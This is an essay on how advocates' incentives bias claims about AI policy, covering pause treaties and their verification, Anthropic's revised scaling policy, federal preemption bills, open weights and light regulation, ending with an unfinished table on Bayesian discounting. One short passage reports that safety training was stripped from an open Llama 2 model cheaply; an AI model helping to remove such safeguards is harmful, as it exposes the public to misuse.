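Campaigners can gain standing by being firm, even though they don't usually have shares to protect. If the director of a campaign to pause AI development admits on television that a treaty might push some research into secret laboratories, opponents will quote her for months, and her allies may blame her for it. She has good tactical reasons not to mention the risk, and after leaving it out of enough interviews, she may stop thinking about it, much as debaters come to believe the side they have to argue. A lobbyist for light regulation has the same problem if he admits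 that one proposed rule would work, and so does an open-weights campaigner who admits that one model was too dangerous to publish.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks this pressure is worse for some advocates than others. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he compares "radicals", who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, with "moderates" like himself, who try to persuade AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures. He accepts the common complaint that moderates become too friendly to the companies, but argues that they also have an advantage because they spend their days trying to persuade people who know a lot about AI.

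If Shlegeris bluffs, the company's engineers notice and think less of him. He can add caveats without losing their attention, and he expects to learn from them. He also makes specific requests, so he can see whether anyone acts on them. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and have less time. They have to grab attention, they need allies they may not agree with, and they can't easily tell whether a politician who claims to support them really does. In his experience, many of them become careless and end up "enthusiastically repeating their slogans".

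Shlegeris says he hasn't settled on an overall view and doesn't think the advantage shows that moderates have the right strategy. He also believes that working inside a company is a substantial risk to one's judgement. His evidence is his impression of people he knows, and he is describing an advantage of his own job.

The argument also depends on what the audience can check well. An engineer at a frontier developer will quickly spot a mistake about how models work, but she is a much less reliable judge of whether her company should stop building them, because she has her own reasons to reject the idea. A moderate could therefore become very accurate about details and stay wrong about the larger question. A radical who talks to many kinds of people might hear that question raised more often, though by people who can't tell whether his technical claims are true.

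Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the best-known radicals, replied to Shlegeris that social life selects moderates for holding beliefs that sound reasonable. He pointed to two analyses from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. One, in 2021, estimated that human-level AI would arrive around 2050. In the other, Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and Yudkowsky claimed that Carlsmith saw only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. Yudkowsky now found both analyses absurd and thought people had accepted them because they made nobody uncomfortable at a party.

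Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky was wrong about the 80 per cent figure, which was Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that there would be strong incentives to build a particular, narrowly defined kind of system. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. This supports part of what Shlegeris says, since informed readers in a discussion thread caught a radical's error that a television audience probably would have missed. It also shows that radicals can choose to address such readers.

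Someone else in the thread distinguished moderate strategies from moderate beliefs. A person can think AI is extremely dangerous and still decide that making small requests of companies is the best use of her time. Yudkowsky objects mostly to the beliefs, while Shlegeris mostly defends the strategy. But the strategy can influence the beliefs, because someone who needs companies to keep inviting her back has a reason to hold beliefs that don't alarm them.

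A commenter criticized Yudkowsky's tone, arguing that when he calls an opponent's mistake obvious in hindsight, people who already lean his way become more confident without learning anything new, and others feel alienated. If so, sounding certain gains a speaker followers whether or not the certainty is justified. Ngo, who is sympathetic to the pause movement, thinks its members have more courage than the rest of the field but doubts that they think clearly enough about politics.

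Nobody has measured whether moderates or radicals are more biased. One could collect and score forecasts from both groups, but people usually remember the forecasts that make their allies look wise or their opponents look foolish, which could skew the sample.

### Employees who funded the other side

OpenAI employees' donations to opponents of their president, Greg Brockman, are a useful test of how far self-interest explains people's views. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance.

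One engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that. With his gifts to another super PAC and three candidates, his political donations came to at least $428,000. Greed does not easily explain why someone would spend that much to support rules that could slow down his own employer. But the other donors gave only about $15,000 combined, so the total is weak evidence of what most of the company's staff think.

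The donors may also have been rewarded for giving. Several of them work on AI safety, and their friends in that field probably approve. Fearn reports that Cerón Uribe thinks four years of safety research could go to waste unless it leads to rules that hold companies to account. That's a sensible reason to want such rules, but it's also the reason one would expect from someone who had spent four years on the research.

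The risk to their jobs seems to have been modest. OpenAI states in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that employees are free to donate in a personal capacity. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told the news site Mission Local that these workers have hard-to-replace skills and presumably job security. An administrator at the same company, or a researcher whose visa depended on the job, might have kept the same opinion private.

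Disapproval from colleagues can stop a person from acting on a belief without changing the belief. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that staff pressure helped stop Brockman's second donation. In the message that Stan quotes, Brockman told staff he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction", but he didn't say that light regulation was a mistake.

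Anthropic's employees have given much more, including a combined $2.2 million that Mission Local traced from five of them to Public First. But Anthropic backs Public First too, so the gifts can't show whether the employees supported binding rules before they joined the company or came to support them while working there.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, announced he was resigning. Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

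Shortly before this, Ngo had written that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to advance the frontier of AI. He took this as a sign that staff had gradually got used to the change. Coxon's resignation shows that at least one person hadn't, and that the prospect of valuable shares doesn't always keep someone from reaching such a conclusion. Mission Local notes that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also left on principle, resigning publicly in July over the company's contract with the Pentagon.

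Coxon's lost shares, like the pay cut of the engineer who left to campaign, are better evidence that he is sincere than that he is right. He may also now face new social rewards. His post had more than 150 million views within days, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warning while promising a bill to pause AI development. If Coxon later came to think that Anthropic was acting responsibly, he would have to tell that audience he had changed his mind.

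One resignation also can't show how many colleagues agree with him. It would suggest about five doubters if one doubter in five resigns publicly, but about five hundred if only one in five hundred does. Outsiders can't tell which of the employees who stayed think Anthropic is doing good, which have doubts but hope to improve it from inside, and which need the money.

Some of those who stayed at Anthropic share Coxon's fears. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's head of alignment reposted Coxon's message and called him "correct" that people there earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. That danger is also Anthropic's reason for wanting careful developers at the front of the field, so an employee can say that AI might end humanity and keep her job, her shares and her friends. She would find it harder to keep all three if she said, as Coxon did, that Anthropic isn't acting responsibly.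 Incentives are therefore more likely to bias her view of the company than her view of the risk.

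## How bias enters the claim that an AI policy is safe

An advocate's incentives could change her answer without making any part of it look unreasonable, because "this policy is safe" combines several estimates. For a policy to make the world safer, roughly five things have to happen:

1. Governments or companies adopt it.
2. Somebody enforces it.
3. The main actors comply.
4. Compliance has the intended effect.
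5. The side effects are small.

Suppose the director of the hypothetical pause campaign estimates the chance of each of the first four, assuming each time that the earlier steps have succeeded. A colleague who will keep his job and friends whatever he concludes puts every chance a fifth lower. These numbers are invented:

| Step | Director | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt a pause | 0.50 | 0.40 |
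| They enforce it | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| The main actors comply | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| The pause has the intended effect | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| All four | 22% | 9% |

The director's answer is about 2.4 times her colleague's (1 / 0.8⁴ ≈ 2.4), yet no single disagreement looks like a sign of bias. Someone who heard them argue only about enforcement, where the director says 80 per cent and her colleague says 64, would probably put the difference down to temperament.

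Whether a 22 per cent chance is good enough depends on how much harm a failed pause would do. Even a 9 per cent chance might be worth having if failure did no harm. In the earlier example, however, the risk of catastrophe was 10 per cent without a pause, 4 per cent with one that worked, and 12 per cent if the research went on in secret. Suppose the risk is also 12 per cent whenever governments adopt a pause and it fails at a later step. Once governments have adopted a pause, the director gives it a 45 per cent chance of working and her colleague gives it 23 per cent. She calculates an overall risk of 8.4 per cent and calls the pause safe, while he calculates 10.2 per cent and doesn't.

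A bias of a fifth at every step is large. Arguing for an assigned side moved the average debater's factual beliefs by only three or four percentage points. Adding 3.5 points to each of the director's estimates would raise her result from 22 to 27 per cent, which matters only if the decision is close. Nobody knows whether years of campaigning have a larger effect.

Critics can misuse the same method, so a long list of obstacles can be as biased as a confident "yes". Someone who wants a policy to look hopeless can split it into ten steps, give each a seemingly generous 85 per cent chance of success, and conclude that the policy has only a 20 per cent chance of working. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. The calculation is misleading because the steps are connected. For example, a government that fought hard to adopt a treaty is more likely to enforce it. A policy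 can also do some good after a step fails, as when an imperfect pause still slows the most dangerous work.

### Optimism without a paymaster

People are often too hopeful about their own plans even when nobody rewards them for it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In the best-known test, which Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published in 1994, psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 56. Even when asked to imagine everything going as badly as it possibly could, they predicted 49 days.

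The students seemed to picture the steps of their plan and give little thought to how similar work had gone before. When people in these experiments did recall past delays, they tended to dismiss them as one-offs. They underestimated their own completion times but not other people's, which suggests that advocates may judge a rival's plan more realistically than their own.

Rewards can make the error worse. In a 1997 study by Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald, taxpayers who expected a refund predicted earlier filing dates for their returns than other taxpayers did, but the difference in when they actually filed was much smaller. Only the extra optimism that the reward produces counts as incentive bias. Even without that bias, a salaried academic who had spent ten years designing a treaty might overrate it because she could picture each part of it working.

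Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has tried to separate optimism from lying. In 2002 he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28 per cent overall and 45 per cent for railways. A later study found that new rail lines attracted only about half the passengers that planners had forecast. These errors multiply, as they do in the pause example, so a line with both costs about 2.9 times as much per passenger as planned (1.45 / 0.5).

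These errors were nearly all in one direction and had not shrunk in seventy years, whereas ordinary forecasting mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as methods improve. Flyvbjerg concluded that strategic misrepresentation was the best explanation. Optimism could also explain the direction, but he doubted that professionals would go on fooling themselves for so long with the results in front of them. Interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs gave his conclusion some support, because American transport planners described reworking their forecasts until their superiors were satisfied. In later work with Massimo Garbuio and Dan Lovallo, Flyvbjerg gave optimism a larger role and expected deception mainly where political pressure is strong.

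The argument about seventy years isn't conclusive, because the people who plan a railway have often moved on before it opens and may never learn from the result. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau also showed in 2013 that overruns can appear even if every estimate is honest and unbiased. If governments build the projects that look cheapest, they will tend to choose ones whose costs somebody happened to underestimate. A similar selection could occur among AI policies if campaigns form around the ones whose early supporters happened to be most hopeful.

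Flyvbjerg could look for patterns because he had hundreds of finished projects. AI policy has only a few forecasts that anyone can score, and a single failed forecast could result from bad luck, honest optimism, incentive bias or lying. Having so few also makes it hard to use the remedy that he and Kahneman recommend, which is to forecast from comparable past cases.

### A pause or treaty

The best argument for a pause is that if nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, every policy that lets development continue depends on a method that doesn't exist yet. Critics of a pause ask how a country would know that its rivals had stopped too. A country that obeyed while another cheated could lose its lead without making anyone safer.

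Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out how states might check. Inspectors would need to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners declare, and that nobody has hidden data centres elsewhere. The researchers describe six ways to gather evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
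- sensors that record things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They expect cheats to be able to evade the first three methods, which are technical, until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews much sooner, but how well these work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

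Treaty supporters can reply that a cheat would have to evade all six methods. If each method has a 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret project and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95 per cent. With only the three human methods, it is 78 per cent. But a state that can frighten its scientists into silence may defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, and if all six methods succeed or fail together, the chance is still 40 per cent. Baker and colleagues call the methods "largely independent". A hopeful advocate who judged each method correctly could still overestimate the chance of detection by treating them as fully independent.

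Even perfect verification might not make a pause safe. These methods are meant to detect thousands of chips running for months. If better algorithms allowed a much smaller cluster to do the same work, every country could comply while the dangerous research continued. Baker and colleagues say that a separate analysis is needed to determine whether a technical rule achieves its purpose. A campaign that persuades a government that AI is powerful enough to need a treaty might also lead that government to decide to build the technology first.

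Opponents can exaggerate the gaps in verification by treating "we can't verify it perfectly" as "we can't verify it". On the invented numbers, a pause needed only a 25 per cent chance of success to lower the risk, and a state might hesitate to cheat if it saw even a moderate chance of getting caught. No country has joined an international pause on AI, so neither side's forecast of compliance has failed. The gaps are real, but unfinished research doesn't show that treaty advocates made a bad forecast, especially if they are asking governments to fund that research.

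### Safety-minded frontier development

Supporters of this policy argue that a careful company at the front of AI development can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are affordable, and give rivals and governments something to copy. But competition may make the company less careful. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest test so far of whether it does.

Anthropic's policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then promises. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would need stronger safeguards before going further. Anthropic later called the policy a "public commitment" that it wouldn't build or release a model able to cause a catastrophe without adequate protection. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that no longer implied the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risk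 acceptable.

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) compared its original hopes with what had happened:

| Hope in 2023 | Anthropic's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would push the company to build better safeguards | It did. Filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse have run since May 2025 |
| Other companies would adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did within months, and laws in California, New York and the EU drew on the idea |
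| Models that reached a danger threshold would create agreement about the risk | Mostly not, because tests couldn't settle whether a model had reached it |
| Governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time companies needed them | Government action was slow, and US policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth |

The thresholds disappointed because a model's risk can be hard to measure, as it was for biological weapons. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished.

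Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the early thinking had overestimated how much tests would reveal and how willing politicians would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. These two failed hopes are as close to demonstrated forecasting errors as AI policy gets. They suited Anthropic because, if governments were going to step in, the company could promise to pause and still expect never to have to choose between keeping its promise and staying at the frontier. Incentive bias would predict such errors, but METR, the nonprofit that developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, published similar hopes without having a frontier business to protect.

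Karnofsky doesn't seem to have been optimistic about security, since he already doubted that a company could protect its models from the most capable governments if very powerful AI arrived soon. He still thought it was useful to agree on the goal, and that companies would "figure something out". He says he didn't expect people to read the policy as a hard promise.

Some people had reason to see Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had explicitly called it one and invited people to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi says the company abandoned many promises, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

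But the policy had always contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the clause first covered only an "extreme emergency", and that a later version extended it to cases where a rival was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Whether that was strategic misrepresentation depends on what Anthropic's staff privately expected, though the clause was public, which is some evidence against deception.

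Karnofsky also says that under the old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models weren't that capable. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a slowdown that could badly damage the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, though he works there and has close personal ties to it. The new policy makes an honest assessment less damaging to Anthropic, but the company also has less to lose by continuing when that assessment is unfavourable. Williams and Freund note that it will still mostly be "grading its own homework".

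People still disagree about whether the revision made the world safer. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the loss of the pause commitment but later saw the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, they note that it kept all its existing safeguards, and they value the regular risk reports it must now publish. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, so any verdict on the February text may soon be out of date.

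The larger dispute is about Karnofsky's preference for safety measures that don't slow companies down. He wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He argues that staff follow the letter of burdensome rules but not the spirit, that these rules provoke a backlash, and that politicians find it much easier to require what companies already do.

Whether Karnofsky's approach of favouring cheap measures reduces risk more than pursuing costly ones depends on each measure's chance of adoption and how much it would cut the risk. Suppose a cheap measure has a 90 per cent chance of adoption and would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9. On average, it removes 0.9 percentage points of risk. Suppose a costly measure would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 4 but has only a 10 per cent chance of adoption. It removes 0.6 points on average, so the cheap measure is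 better. The costly measure would be better if its chance of adoption were above 15 per cent.

Someone at a frontier developer has an incentive to give a low estimate of the chance that politicians will accept costly measures. Companies can also help make that estimate come true, because politicians ask them what is feasible. Williams and Freund argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for binding rules. Anthropic has since given another $20 million to a group that campaigns for such rules. Advocates of costly measures have the opposite incentive, and may overrate what politicians would accept. Karnofsky doesn't believe that voluntary policies can make the risk very low on their own, so he and his critics agree on more than their dispute suggests.

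### Federal or state regulation

The main attraction of binding regulation is that it covers every developer, so a careful one can comply without falling behind. But the law has to pass first. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the state Senate in 2026 after a letter from the White House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator, so the bill's failure may be weak evidence about the next attempt.

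In Congress, supporters of regulation argued with one another over preemption, where federal law overrides state law. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and allow independent audits. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors' argument for a single standard: "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines."

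Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft contained the best federal safety rules anyone had proposed, but he still wanted Congress to reject it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains what states can't do well. Illinois requires audits but lets AI companies choose and pay their auditors, and its standards are vague, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke their licences. California requires companies to publish a safety plan, and xAI complied with a very thin one. A federal agency could set a minimum quality for these plans.

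But Bullock expected courts to read the preemption clause broadly. The clause covered laws "specifically regulating" development, and in similar cases judges have considered what a law does as well as what it is called. It could therefore have overridden laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. It would also have stopped states from passing stronger safety laws from 2027 to 2029, when the risks might be much greater.

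Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, fought the draft. *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, the group's announcement by MacKenzie, quotes its president, Brad Carson, as saying that the bill takes the existing floor for state laws and "turns it into a federal ceiling". The group also ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. In *The Flood*, Leicht, who admits that he liked the draft, complains that the advertisements left out its safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings.

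Leicht thinks the opponents were betting on a better deal later. Suppose the June draft would have cut the risk by one percentage point and a better law would cut it by two. Holding out makes sense only if the better law has more than a 50 per cent chance of passing, and delay raises the chance required. An advocate whose allies hate preemption has a reason to overestimate the better law's chances, while one who wants credit for a deal has a reason to underestimate them.

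The text did improve. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents it as a targeted bill that still avoids a patchwork of state rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, writes that more than 200 state legislators had signed a letter against the earlier preemption clause. The new clause covers only auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

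A better bill appeared within seven weeks, so anyone who thought in June that no better text was available was wrong. It's less clear that holding out worked, because LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in early September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that states would lose their powers immediately and permanently, while the new auditing system would take years to set up.

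Both sides may have misjudged the original clause. The campaign warned in its announcement that the draft would freeze state laws protecting children. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly override a Texas law that covers, among other things, AI systems built to produce child abuse material, but he was unsure about many states' rules on chatbots for children. The warning therefore had a legal basis, though it sounded more certain than his analysis. King calls the clause "measured", while Bullock calls it "sweeping", and no court has interpreted the wording, so the disagreement is unresolved. Advertisements are also poor evidence of what campaigners believe, because campaigners choose them for their effect on voters.

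Even a law that everyone obeys could fail to cover developers it should. Under the FRONTIER Act, the strictest audits apply to companies that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. King points out that a company with huge research spending and no revenue would escape them. The bill also defines a frontier model by a threshold of training computation, which officials may raise but not lower. A more efficient developer could train an equally dangerous model below that threshold.

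The FRONTIER Act would require an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and would let the Secretary issue an emergency order (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). But that order could come too late if the auditor never examines the company.

### Open weights

A developer can publish a model's weights without a treaty or a vote, so adoption, enforcement and compliance are much easier for supporters of open weights than for the other camps. Supporters argue that publication lets outside researchers find flaws, gives defenders the same tools as attackers, and stops a few companies from controlling the technology. The dispute is mainly about side effects, because publication can't be undone. A company that finds its closed model is helping people make weapons can block the requests or withdraw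 the model, but copies of published weights stay on other people's computers.

Safety training offers little protection once a model has been published. In 2023, Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and their colleagues removed it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Anyone who had expected the training to hold against a determined user was wrong. It doesn't follow that publishing the model was a mistake, since a model without safety training is dangerous only if it has dangerous capabilities.

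Small risks also add up when releases are permanent. Suppose each release has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing serious harm that nobody foresaw. Over fifty releases, the chance that at least one causes such harm is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Each developer can truthfully call its own release low-risk even though the policy that allows all fifty will probably lead to serious harm.

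Supporters reply that a release should be judged by the harm it adds beyond what other tools already allow. If a criminal can get the same help from a textbook, a stolen closed model or last year's open model, the new release adds little. Supporters also say that developers can wait to publish a model until people have used similar closed ones for a year without disaster. Both replies get weaker as models become more capable, because there is no earlier model to compare with the newest abilities.

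In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Open-weights advocates often cite this as a false alarm, but OpenAI had described the delay as a precaution under uncertainty, and a precaution can be sensible even if the harm never comes. It is still unclear whether much stronger models can be published safely, and the harmless release of a weak one is little evidence that they can.

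### Light regulation

Advocates of light regulation can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that rules written too early will guard against the wrong dangers, or that a country which slows its own developers will be less able to defend itself. An article in Lawfare opposes restrictive state laws on security grounds, arguing that rivals are already putting AI into weapons and that "second-rate AI" would leave the United States less able to counter them or to stop terrorists who use AI to develop bioweapons.

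Critics' main objection to waiting is about timing. Waiting is safe only if a danger becomes visible early enough to build effective safeguards before it can cause a catastrophe. Bullock argues that building them takes a long time, because a government can't acquire technical staff and regulatory experience in days or even months. Critics of the FRONTIER Act argue against preemption by saying that the Act's auditing system would take years to set up, which is also a reason not to start late.

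Both sides can cite events from 2026. By Bullock's account, the Trump administration spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. The administration then ordered a voluntary testing programme, and on 12 June its use of export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw a related model, Fable 5, from public use.

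The officials who had dismissed the concerns seem to have misjudged how soon the problem would arrive. That is an error about W, and we can't infer from it why they made it. A supporter of light regulation can answer that T was short, since the government acted within about two months under laws it already had. Bullock instead sees an improvised response, on doubtful legal authority and with no due process for the company, and doesn't think it would work reliably in a worse emergency.

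Companies can also build safeguards before any law requires them, as Anthropic did with its filters against weapons misuse. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation counters that all three leading developers have weakened their safety commitments or found ways round them in the past two years. That is a fair description of Anthropic's promises about future models, but it could mislead readers into thinking the company had removed existing protections. A campaign for binding rules has a reason to make voluntary ones sound worse than they are, and developers have the opposite incentive.

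No one yet knows how much warning there will be before the next danger. With two years' warning, a legislature could wait for clearer evidence and still have time to act, but with two months, the only safeguards available will be the ones that companies and governments have already built.

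## When an advocate's motive is a reason to doubt the claim

A legislator who can't tell whether inspectors would catch a secret AI project, or how much warning the next danger will give, may look at who gains from each answer instead. When the director of the pause campaign assures her that a pause is safe, she might reason like this:

1. The director gains if people believe that a pause is safe.
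2. Gains like hers tend to distort what people believe and say.
3. So her assurance deserves less weight than the same assurance from someone with nothing to gain.

This is the argument from motive. It doesn't imply that a pause is unsafe, or even that the director is biased. People who use it in public often wrongly treat the motive as proof that the claim is false.

It's usually easy to show that an advocate gains something from her position, but she may also lose something. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Yet Anthropic's warnings about AI have also made it enemies around the president, which *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) calls worrisome for investors as the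 company prepares to list on the stock market. A useful test is whether the advocate would be better or worse off if she reached the opposite conclusion. The pause director would clearly be worse off, because her donors would leave, but it's much less clear whether Anthropic would be.

There is decent evidence that what people stand to gain distorts their beliefs on average, but it is a poor guide to any one person. Debaters shifted towards their assigned side on average, though on one motion they shifted away from it. This evidence justifies the legislator in giving somewhat less weight to a claim because of the speaker's incentives, but it doesn't establish how much less.

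The conclusion also depends on two conditions that the list leaves out. First, the legislator must be relying on the director's word. If the legislator can check the reasons herself, she doesn't need to know who offered them. Second, the director's greater knowledge must not outweigh her bias. If the director has studied treaties for ten years and the only disinterested person available has studied them for an afternoon, the director may still be the better guide.

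### Objections to arguing from motive

Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. A campaigner who benefits personally from believing that a pause in AI development is safe can still be right that it is.

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to a related mistake, that of assuming an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led him to his error. He named it after an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father arguing that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and the boy concludes that he never needs to refute anyone again.

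Lewis gave the example of a man who works through his accounts and decides that he is rich. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, we have to check his arithmetic rather than study his psychology. His wishes matter only if the arithmetic is wrong, because they may then help explain the mistake. Lewis also saw that both sides of a dispute can attack each other's motives. A lobbyist may say that the director of a pro-pause group only wants to keep her donors, and she may say that he only wants to keep his clients, but neither has discussed whether a pause would work.

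Lewis's rule works for anyone who can do the sum. But if the man asks for a loan, mentions his large balance and won't show us the accounts, his wish for the loan is a good reason to be careful. Legislators are often in this position with claims about AI, because they don't have the time, technical training or documents to check them.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes a broader case against accusations of bias in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), arguing that anyone can find a bias behind any position. People who want to colonise the moon may have read too much science fiction, and people who don't may dislike technology or the president who supports the idea. Similarly, an engineer who thinks AI is dangerous may enjoy feeling important, and one who thinks it's safe may be protecting his shares. We also notice biases against our own side more readily. In an experiment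 Alexander cites, supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video, which its makers had tried to keep neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other.

He also thinks we have no clear principle for deciding whether to trust people more or less when they have more at stake. A teacher has more at stake than a plumber in a debate about teachers' pay, which seems a reason to discount the teacher's view. But when King Edward debates a Jew about whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be monstrous to discount the Jew's view because he has a stake.

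Part of this puzzle goes away if we separate what a policy would do to someone from whether it would work. A Jewish person facing expulsion is the best authority on how terrible it would be. An engineer at a frontier developer knows better than a legislator what a pause would do to her career, but that doesn't give her special insight into whether other countries would cheat.

Alexander's most practical complaint is that someone accused of bias can't do anything useful about it. If she examines her opinion and it still seems right, she can only drop a view she believes or accuse her critic of bias in return. He does accept arguments about bias when the information is surprising, when someone has measured the bias, when a less biased source is available, or when a trusted friend raises the matter in private. He thinks it is most valuable to look for bias in oneself. For instance, he suspects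 that he is biased against communism, so he reads more communist books.

Drug trials meet these conditions fairly well. Readers may not know who paid for a trial, Oostrom measured the effect of sponsorship, and some trials have no sponsor. In AI policy, the funding is often surprising, but nobody has measured the bias, and most people who know the subject well have taken a side. A legislator who ignored everyone with a stake would have few experts left, but she can still give less weight to what each of them says.

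### Taking someone's word and checking an argument

Separating testimony from argument resolves much of the dispute. Testimony is a claim we accept because of who makes it, while an argument gives reasons we can examine ourselves. Motive matters for testimony because an advocate's word is useful only if she would have said something different had the truth been different. Motive hardly matters for an argument we can check completely, such as a proof, because who paid for it doesn't affect whether it is valid.

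Most of what advocates say combines claims that others can check with the advocates' own judgement. Suppose the director tells the legislator that a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe if the chance of full compliance is above 25 per cent, and that the chance is 30 per cent. The legislator can check the 25 per cent threshold using the three risk figures in the earlier example, so the director's salary is irrelevant to it. The 30 per cent is the director's judgement, which the legislator mostly has to take on trust.

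Advocates usually also imply that they have left out nothing important. A report on treaty verification could describe every inspection method correctly and never mention that better algorithms might make small, easily hidden data centres dangerous. Checking each sentence wouldn't reveal the omission, so an advocate's motive is relevant even when every statement in the report is accurate.

This suggests using motive to decide what to check. Someone with an hour to spend on the director's report should skip the arithmetic and ask a critic of the treaty what the report left out. If the critic finds several errors and they all favour a pause, Lewis's condition is met. The director's motive is then a reasonable explanation for the errors, and a reason to expect more of the same kind.

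### The discount in numbers

For the part that is testimony, probability theory gives a way to work out the discount. The likelihood ratio of a statement is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes's rule,

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the legislator starts by thinking that a pause is as likely to be safe as unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 1. She thinks the director would endorse a pause with probability 0.95 if it is safe and 0.70 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.70, or 1.36, and odds of 1.36 to 1 are a probability of 58 per cent. An independent reviewer who would endorse a safe pause with probability 0.80 and an unsafe one with probability 0.20 has a likelihood ratio of 4. All these numbers are invented, and they assume that each person either endorses the policy or criticises it:

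| What the legislator hears | Probability of hearing it if the policy is safe | If it is unsafe | Her belief that the policy is safe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
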